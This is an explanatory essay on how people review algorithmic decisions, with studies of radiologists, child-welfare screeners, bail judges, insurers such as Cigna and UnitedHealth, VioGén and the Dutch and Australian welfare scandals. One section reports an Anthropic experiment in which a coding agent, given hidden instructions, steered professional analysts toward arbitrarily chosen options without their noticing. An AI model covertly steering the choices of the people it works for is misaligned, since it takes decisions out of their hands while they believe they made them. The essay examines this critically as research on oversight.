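The form of an explanation seems to matter, though Green doubted that explanations help much and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* largely supports that view. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to check against the image than a list does.

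*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of warnings with 72 physicians. The Lahore University of Management Sciences registration of the trial describes a display that combines the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Physicians can't identify which answers to doubt from the usual accuracy alone. The colours can help them do so only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Showing a colour that signals high confidence next to a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than showing no colour.

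### Choices with more than one good answer

Whether a heart sound is normal or abnormal doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But many professional decisions have several defensible answers, and when the options are all defensible, a reviewer has no error to find.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. People usually assume they do, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The researchers had 50 professional analysts work with Anthropic's coding agent for about an hour. The analysts had to estimate the benefits of an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

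The analysts had to make four choices about method. According to *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), they could, for example, measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the AI agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions required it to be honest and to switch options if the data clearly pointed the other way.

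The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. A coin flip had decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50 percent if the agent had had no influence.

A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent would favour, but the agent had less influence here. Its preference changed the probability of a given recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the recommendation also depended on the four earlier choices. The researchers could correctly predict 82 percent of recommendations using only the options the agent had favoured in those choices, compared with 61 percent if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an agent that influences the earlier choices may largely settle a decision that a manager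 has kept for herself.

None of the analysts made a mistake by the usual standard, since a competent person could have chosen either option. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance normally requires there to be a correct answer, because it measures whether people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Here the question is who made the choice. A colleague who checked the analysis for errors would have found none, and could not have known that a coin flip had determined most of it.

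The agent would have argued equally well for the other option if the coin had landed differently, and most of the analysts would probably have accepted that too. They usually heard only one side, and in 39 percent of the choices they neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives. This weakens the argument that the analysts did decide because the agent gave them good reasons, and that they are as responsible as anyone who takes a colleague's good advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along.

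Participants also could not say afterwards how much the agent had influenced them. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents. Researchers showed students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it. Asking reviewers whether they exercised independent judgement is therefore a poor way to find out whether they did.

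The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. They might have resisted more in a field they knew well. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. The agent in the trial had secret instructions to favour one side, but agents can have preferences without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without them, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many organisations use that agent, they may all make the same debatable choices, while each believes its own experts made them.

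Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Hearing both sides would at least show analysts that they have a choice. Forming a view first may not be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed.

The same thing could happen when Nina's caseworker has to decide whether five weeks was "a reasonable time" to report a change in earnings after a stay in hospital. Suppose the agency's software drafts a well-argued paragraph for the view that five weeks was too long, and the caseworker signs it. She may believe she reached that view herself, though she might have signed the opposite paragraph just as readily. If the agency wants her own judgement, it may have to give her the file without the software's answer.

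## When the human knows something the machine does not

When Nina's caseworker learns from the employer that the extra £340 was holiday pay, she has what economists call private information, here meaning anything the reviewer can see or find out that the system can't. Private information is the main reason to think a reviewer could improve on the decisions of software that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

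A person who knows something the machine does not still has to use that knowledge well. Suppose a child protection agency gives 100 reported families the same risk score, and 20 of the children will come to serious harm unless someone visits. A rule based on the score has to treat all 100 families alike. If the agency can visit only 30 and picks them at random, it will reach about 6 of the 20 children. If a staff member who has spoken to the callers chooses the families, she might reach 15. But if she is swayed by something unrelated to the danger, such as how upset a caller sounds, she will reach only about 6, and a misleading clue could make her do worse than chance.

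Participants in most experiments with planted machine errors had hardly any evidence beyond what the machine had, so these experiments reveal little about what happens when the human knows something the machine does not. Studies of people at work are more useful, and their results vary widely by field.

### What a screener hears on the call

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate certain allegations, such as sexual abuse. For most reports of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016 they have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each family a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the county would place the child in foster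 care within two years. Its data included earlier reports, criminal records and use of public services, but nothing from the current call.

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. The screeners ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether the parents have a drug problem. One screener pointed out that the tool does not use the allegation, even if it is "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids".

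One family had a score of 20, the highest possible, after a long history with county services. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve nothing. Another family scored 11, which the screener considered low. She recommended an investigation anyway, because the caller described drug use and the report also mentioned young children, neglected teeth and earlier truancy. She would have closed it if there had been only one or two of these concerns. A family's score also stays high when someone calls again, even though the screener may know that a colleague has just visited and found nothing wrong.

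### A fault in the scores

For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault made the tool read some records as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether screeners could tell when a score was wrong. This appears to be the exception Green acknowledged when he wrote that people are bad at overseeing algorithms.

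The researchers compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the tool should have given. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, but to only about 30 percent of the others. The two figures would have been the same if staff had just followed the displayed score. The findings also supported the staff's choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

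Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the riskiest families "mandatory", and a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate them. The county investigated 66 percent of all families with this label and 57 percent of those who had it only because of the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had heard the call, had learned the job before the tool existed, and could open the original records, which still contained the correct values. The tool was supposed to use those records too, so they weren't strictly private to the screeners, but the screeners could check them without relying on the tool. New staff who have only ever worked with a score might not think to look at the records.

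Even a correct score can lead to a bad decision, so the screeners weren't necessarily right when they agreed with the corrected score. The investigators' findings are better evidence, but they exist only for families the county chose to visit.

### Race and the score

Cheng and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions itself, by investigating every family that scored 15 or more. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected figures for reports that staff had discretion over:

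| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" families only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Following the rule based on a score of 15 would have meant investigating more families than the staff did, which could explain part of the rule's larger gap. But following a rule limited to "mandatory" families would have meant investigating far fewer, and the gap would still have been larger than the staff's.

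Many staff thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public services. The county's records don't show when a family pays for a private therapist, but they do show when a poorer family uses public services for the same problems. Black families in the county have more of this contact on average, so correcting for it reduces the racial gap even if nobody is thinking about race. A supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". But some screeners did consider race, because they believed callers were quicker to report Black families.

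A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because if the Black children in these reports were in more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave some of them unprotected. The original analysis found the tool more accurate than the staff who used it, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the staff were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

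The tool may also have reduced the racial gap in the staff's decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards, mostly among families with high scores, for whom an investigation had become the default. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool. The table, by contrast, shows almost no change after 2016, but the paper covers more years and adjusts for differences between the reports. Together, the studies suggest that the gap would have been larger with the tool alone, and may have been somewhat larger with the staff alone.

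### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Accuracy is hard to measure here because the decision affects the outcome. The county can remove a child only after it gets involved with the family. If it ignores a report and the child stays at home, the child may have been safe, or nobody may have checked. Past decisions therefore determine whose outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Cheng and colleagues could not avoid this problem. They judged the tool's hypothetical decisions by what happened after the staff's real ones, and warned that this could distort the result.

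Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) got much further by using hospital records, which exist whether or not an agency visits a family. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal into foster care. As in Allegheny, the score summarised the family's history and left out the current allegation.

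Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but that difference could be due to chance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it didn't lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from following the score. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm when the team had seen a score. Since the agency investigated none of these children in either group, the difference suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. This result is only marginally significant,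 but another measure is consistent with it. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited after a team had used the score, compared with 6 percent otherwise.

Grimon and Mills used the teams' notes to investigate why a score that summarized a family's past helped the teams judge its present situation. When a score was available, the teams were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody in their notes, or to use words such as "new" and "prior". The researchers think the teams could concentrate on what had changed because the score saved them from piecing together the family's history. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

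The trial gives stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that they made better decisions than the software would have made alone. The law didn't allow the software to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how well it would have done. They assumed, generously to the software, that children whom the teams had investigated but the software would have passed over would have been just as well off without a visit. The teams with scores still did slightly better than the software, whatever realistic benefit an investigation was assumed to have, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trial included only 170 Black children, too few to settle whether the score reduced racial gaps.

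The teams in the trial had an advantage partly because the agency chose to give the software a narrow set of data. A newer system could read a transcript of the call, which would leave a team with less information that the software lacks.

### Judges who see the defendant

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial also has private information. She sees him in court, hears his lawyer and may notice that his family has come. Researchers who want to know whether this information improves her decisions face the best-known form of the selective labels problem, because a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if it releases him.

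Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 20 percent of them miss a court date. Software identifies 100 of the 300 she jailed whose records look like those of the people she released. It predicts that 20 of them would miss a court date, and recommends releasing all 100. But perhaps she jailed them because of something they said in court, and 60 of them would have missed one. The records can't show whether 20 or 60 is correct, because all 100 were in jail and couldn't miss a court date.

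Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of New York City courts, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges were much more lenient than others. For example, if a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the software pick 10 more to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The software only jails people whom a judge released, so the researchers know what each of them did after release.

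The software chose much better than the strict judges. In a broader simulation, which required more assumptions about the people in jail, the software could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates.

The researchers then trained a model to imitate the judges using only the facts on record, and it made better decisions than the judges did. The model left out everything else that had influenced the judges, including a defendant's manner and the judge's own mood. On average, then, those other influences made the judges' decisions worse.

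Some judges override algorithms well, even though the average result is poor. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it. They also relied on near-random assignment, comparing judges who released different shares of defendants to estimate how people with a given score would have behaved if judges had released them all. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

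Overrides can also treat groups unequally. Albright studied a Kentucky reform that gave judges a default recommendation based on risk scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, which widened the gap further. Albright avoided the selective labels problem by measuring the judges' decisions, which courts record for every defendant. Her figures therefore can't show which overrides were mistaken.

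Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which giving the court a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge.

### Judges with other aims

One possible defense of the judges is that they had aims the researchers didn't measure. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to offenders with higher risk scores but were lenient with young offenders with high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because of his age. If researchers count only later crimes, her leniency looks like a bad prediction.

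To address this objection, Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the software's gains came from releasing more violent people or jailing more members of minorities. They found that it could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time. New York law also required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so a judge with other aims may have exceeded her authority.

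No study can check every aim a judge might have. A judge might release a mother to keep her children out of care, even though she is likely to miss her court date. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the law lets the judge consider, and better data wouldn't settle it. The defence can explain why a judge's overrides fail to prevent missed court dates, but not why she would treat similar defendants more harshly after a shocking case.

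The screeners in Allegheny had a stronger case that their aim differed from the tool's. They told Cheng and colleagues that they were looking for immediate danger, while the tool predicted events up to two years away. Some foster care placements also have more to do with conflict between a teenager and a parent than with abuse. A screener could therefore do her job well and still score badly on the outcomes the tool predicted.

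### Radiologists and the patient's history

Radiologists may know why a doctor ordered a scan, while the software sees only the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested how much this knowledge helps. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with the image alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Specialists had assessed every X-ray to provide a standard for comparison, so selective labels weren't a problem.

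The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI was good at the task. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two errors when combining the AI's prediction with their own reading. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight relative to their reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. Suppose 1 in 10 patients has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in people with pneumonia, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 percent. The AI then detects the same shadow. If she counts it again, she multiplies the odds by six and gets 36 to 9, or 80 percent, although she has learned nothing new.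 Suppose she instead learns that the patient has a fever, which is three times as common with pneumonia whatever the X-ray looks like. The fever is separate evidence, so she is right to raise the odds to 18 to 9, or 67 percent.

The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance. This is an argument for deferral, even though the radiologists had useful private information. It may not apply to every use of AI. In MASAI, for example, the software also decided how many radiologists would read each image.

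### Applicants with no correct answer

University admissions present a different problem, because no outcome would prove a decision right. A selective university wants students who will do well academically, but it also wants a varied class and people to fill its orchestra. Lee and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether showing an admissions officer a higher score for the same applicant makes her more likely to admit them.

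Researchers ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They had built two models, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores out of ten to 73 percent of the applicants. The university showed its staff one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random, without telling them which model. Staff also read recommendation letters and school reports that neither model had used.

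Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, analysts usually chose whichever option a coin flip had led the agent to favour. A bare number may be easier to disregard than an argument, and the university had told its staff to treat the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention.

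The result rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, so the experiment can't exclude an effect that would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the staff ignored the scores or used them while allowing for their imprecision. Staff who ignore a score avoid its arbitrary differences but also gain nothing from it. The experiment shows that the choice of model didn't matter much, but not that the staff used the letters and reports well.

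### Why some reviewers did better

The screeners, social workers and radiologists had information that bore directly on the decision. A caller who says there is no food in the house is describing the danger the agency wants to prevent, and the radiologists' clinical histories improved accuracy. A defendant's manner in court is vivid, but it may reveal little about whether he will come back in three months. Having information the software lacks is therefore not enough to improve a decision, and it can make a confident reviewer's decisions worse.

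The social workers in Colorado also knew what their score left out. Their training gave the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whose case they had to investigate whatever the score. Another example was a child with a long history and a new report that didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The social workers could treat the score as a summary of the past and add what they had heard. The radiologists had a harder task because they and the AI were looking at the same image, and nobody had told them how much their evidence overlapped with the AI's.

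Working with colleagues may also have helped. The Colorado teams had to agree on each decision, and Allegheny screeners often asked nearby colleagues about a doubtful report, while a bail judge usually decides alone. But Grimon and Mills found no clear evidence that larger teams prevented more harm, and the county hadn't assigned team sizes at random. Apart from the clinical histories, none of these studies varied one such condition while holding the others constant, so the explanations remain tentative.

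The screeners caught many of the scores that were too low, even though Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners never learned what happened to the families they had investigated or left alone. Feedback therefore can't explain their success. They presumably caught these errors because they could check a score against the call and the records on the same day. A judge has nothing comparable to check a prediction against.

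## What the human decides in systems now in use

A call screener in Allegheny County hears the allegation, can open the family's records and recommends whether anyone should visit. Many other reviewers have a much smaller part in the decision. To compare them, it helps to ask what they decide, what they see, how long they have, whether they may disagree and what burdens or penalties that brings, and how often they disagree.

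Organisations readily answer the first question but seldom publish an answer to the last. For American health insurers, many of the answers come from leaked documents and lawsuits, and the insurers dispute some of them.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, checks some claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. If the codes on a claim match the list, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna, called a medical director, who can sign a denial. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

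In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and one doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said the doctors never opened a patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

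Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. But even on Cigna's account, the doctor sees little that the software didn't have, so she can check that it compared the codes correctly but can't tell whether the patient needed the test.

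Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

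A medical director could presumably decline to sign a denial. But Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and opening a file would have slowed them down. ProPublica's figures cover only denials, so they don't show how often a director disagreed with the software.

Former Cigna executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it. Cigna therefore paid many small claims without question. The records show that in 2014 it considered adding, and later added, a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, ordinary reviews would have cost more than the claims. The legal requirement for a doctor's review had protected these patients partly by making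 denials expensive, and that protection was lost when doctors could meet the requirement by signing denials in batches.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led PxDx's development, told ProPublica that the system cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. This would be a good defence if the codes alone determined whether a test was necessary, as income determines a tax bill under a fixed rule. Cigna argues that its coverage policies specify when each test is necessary, and that its doctors will reverse a denial if a patient appeals with better evidence. But the company estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

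Six patients have sued Cigna in California, alleging that its doctors rubber-stamped denials. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits and all claims by three of the six. He let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes his decision to let them continue to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

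A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) ended a fourth patient's claims in August 2026, which leaves two patients in the case. Later that month the lawyers were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the two patients apply in late October to represent other policyholders, and that written arguments on that point finish in March 2027. The court has therefore not decided whether the doctors' review was adequate, and the 1.2 seconds is still a figure from leaked records that Cigna contests. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

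### A projected length of stay

Older patients often need weeks in a nursing facility after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to project how long these patients will stay. Patients and their families allege that the company used these projections in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment.

UnitedHealth says its staff don't use the tool to decide coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, described it as a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, according to Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The two sides therefore disagree about what the human decides. The company says its staff apply Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, with the projection as background, while the patients say the projection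 determines coverage.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves that question for later. The patients' contract claims have survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A company that promises a human decision may therefore have to show that it provided one, even if no law required one.

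The best evidence so far concerns how hard it is for staff to disagree with a projection. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health publication STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours, so staff could hardly depart from the projection if the goal applied to every patient. If it applied to the average, they could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays.

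In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The court refused the patients' request for the tool's source code. Both decisions seem sensible, because the code could show how nH Predict reaches a number but not what happened to an employee who ignored it.

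The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company behind the tool, in 2019. The insurer adopted naviHealth's services and software together, so it's unclear from this figure which was responsible.

This case hasn't reached a trial either. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until mid-September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence about the premiums patients had paid.

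### Red, amber and green applicants

Recruitment software can score job applicants from their written answers and skills tests, using weights that the recruiter sets for qualities such as adaptability. In 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published findings from employers that use these tools. Most of them described the software as decision support, since a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

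The ICO gives the example of a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

The manager's employer hasn't hidden anything from her, and she is free to disagree with the software's ratings. She could open a red candidate's answers, find them excellent and invite the person to an interview. But that would take time, and she has no reason to look when there are enough green candidates to fill the job. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software rates 600 of them red, and 30 of those would have been good at the job. The manager can discover that a green candidate is weak, but she will probably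 never learn that those 30 people were rated wrongly.

The same process can therefore give one applicant a human decision and another an automated one. Britain's welfare department also divides requests for advances this way, but its software approves requests and a person has to make any refusal. The employers had this backwards, because they gave human attention to the people who got good news and almost none to those with a reason to complain.

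The ICO says employers can keep using the software if they either make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards for that. Its example of proper review is a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers, weighs them against other material such as CVs, and then decides. Human involvement in designing the scoring model doesn't count, because it happens before anyone applies. Similar doubts about what a reviewer had contributed arose when Uber drivers challenged the company's decisions about them in court.

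### Police officers who can only raise the score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer uses a system called VioGén to assess the danger she is in. Officers made more than 7.1 million assessments with it between 2007 and January 2025.

Spain's Interior Ministry set the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. An officer fills in a form about risk factors and must never leave this to the woman. The officer should compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. The software then rates the risk as low, medium, high or extreme, and the police must provide the protection measures set for that level. The officer has to complete an assessment before the woman leaves the station, but can revise it for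 up to 72 hours.

The officer may raise the risk level if something that the form doesn't cover suggests greater danger, but the rules don't provide for lowering it. This makes sense if leaving a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe. It also means that an officer can correct the software when it understates a woman's risk, but can't move protection from a woman whose risk it has overstated to one who needs it more.

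AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which police officers kept VioGén's automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the police leave the decision to the algorithm. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) calls this automation bias and says officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs.

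The 95 percent alone doesn't establish that. Suppose the software rates 1,000 women low-risk and 50 of them will be attacked again. An officer with perfect foresight would raise the scores of those 50 and keep the other 950, or 95 percent. An officer who raised 50 scores at random would also keep 95 percent, but would protect only two or three of the women in danger. To tell these officers apart, someone has to find out what happened to the women whose scores they raised and the women whose scores they kept.

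The figure also leaves out the judgement officers make before the score is calculated. An officer has to decide whether a man's behaviour counts as controlling, and whether there is enough evidence to answer "yes". VioGén's rating therefore depends on the officer's judgement, and because she has heard the woman's account, she has much more information than Cigna's doctors had. The risk is that she then treats the rating as an independent opinion, when it is partly based on her own answers.

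Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid in 2022, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in jail and killed her seven weeks later.

The same article says that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), an assessment led by Martínez Garay, finds this claim consistent with the available data. It also urges caution in blaming the system for failing to predict killings, which are so rare that any attempt to predict them raises a great many false alarms. The vast majority of women whom VioGén rates low-risk suffer no later attack. Its high ratings are less accurate, though police protection probably prevents some of the attacks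 they predict. The assessment also finds tentative signs that women born outside Spain receive less protection, and says the ministry publishes too little data for anyone to check.

The officers' training may be part of the problem. Critics quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* said that few officers had any education in gender-based violence and that some relied on the software blindly. But hardly anyone thought women would be safer without the software.

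Officers also get misleading feedback. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that police data usually leave out what the police did to protect someone. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and patrols then keep her husband away, the record looks the same as if she had never been in danger, so a correct decision can look like a false alarm.

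The 2025 rules add another possible check. Police must now tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, whereas only 35 percent of women in the Eticas audit knew their score. A woman who learns that the police consider her low-risk can tell them about anything they have missed.

### Dutch parents and Australian debts

Only one of the two welfare scandals often cited as proof of what happens when governments automate involved a government removing the human check. In the other, staff reviewed the files that the software flagged.

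The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and a civil servant reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the civil servant received no information about why an application had scored high. The model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk, and a reviewer who doesn't know that nationality raised a score can't discount it. She may well look for some other explanation, and in a file full of childcare contracts and invoices she has a good chance of finding a mistake.

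A small mistake could be ruinous. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards childcare and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove that it had paid only €800. For years, officials interpreted the law to mean that the family had to repay the whole €10,000, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

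The model caused only part of this. Many families became suspects because officials were investigating their childcare agency. A more careful reviewer could have cleared some innocent parents, but she couldn't have done much for the family that was €200 short as long as her superiors and the courts agreed that it owed €10,000. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but it didn't follow her advice for years.

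Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings claimants had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. Before the scheme, officers investigated the mismatches they found and could get payslips from employers. From 2015 the government shifted that work to claimants. If they didn't explain a mismatch, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

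A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and claim benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings while she claims. The system would average her pay over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 a fortnight, and treat her as having failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed.

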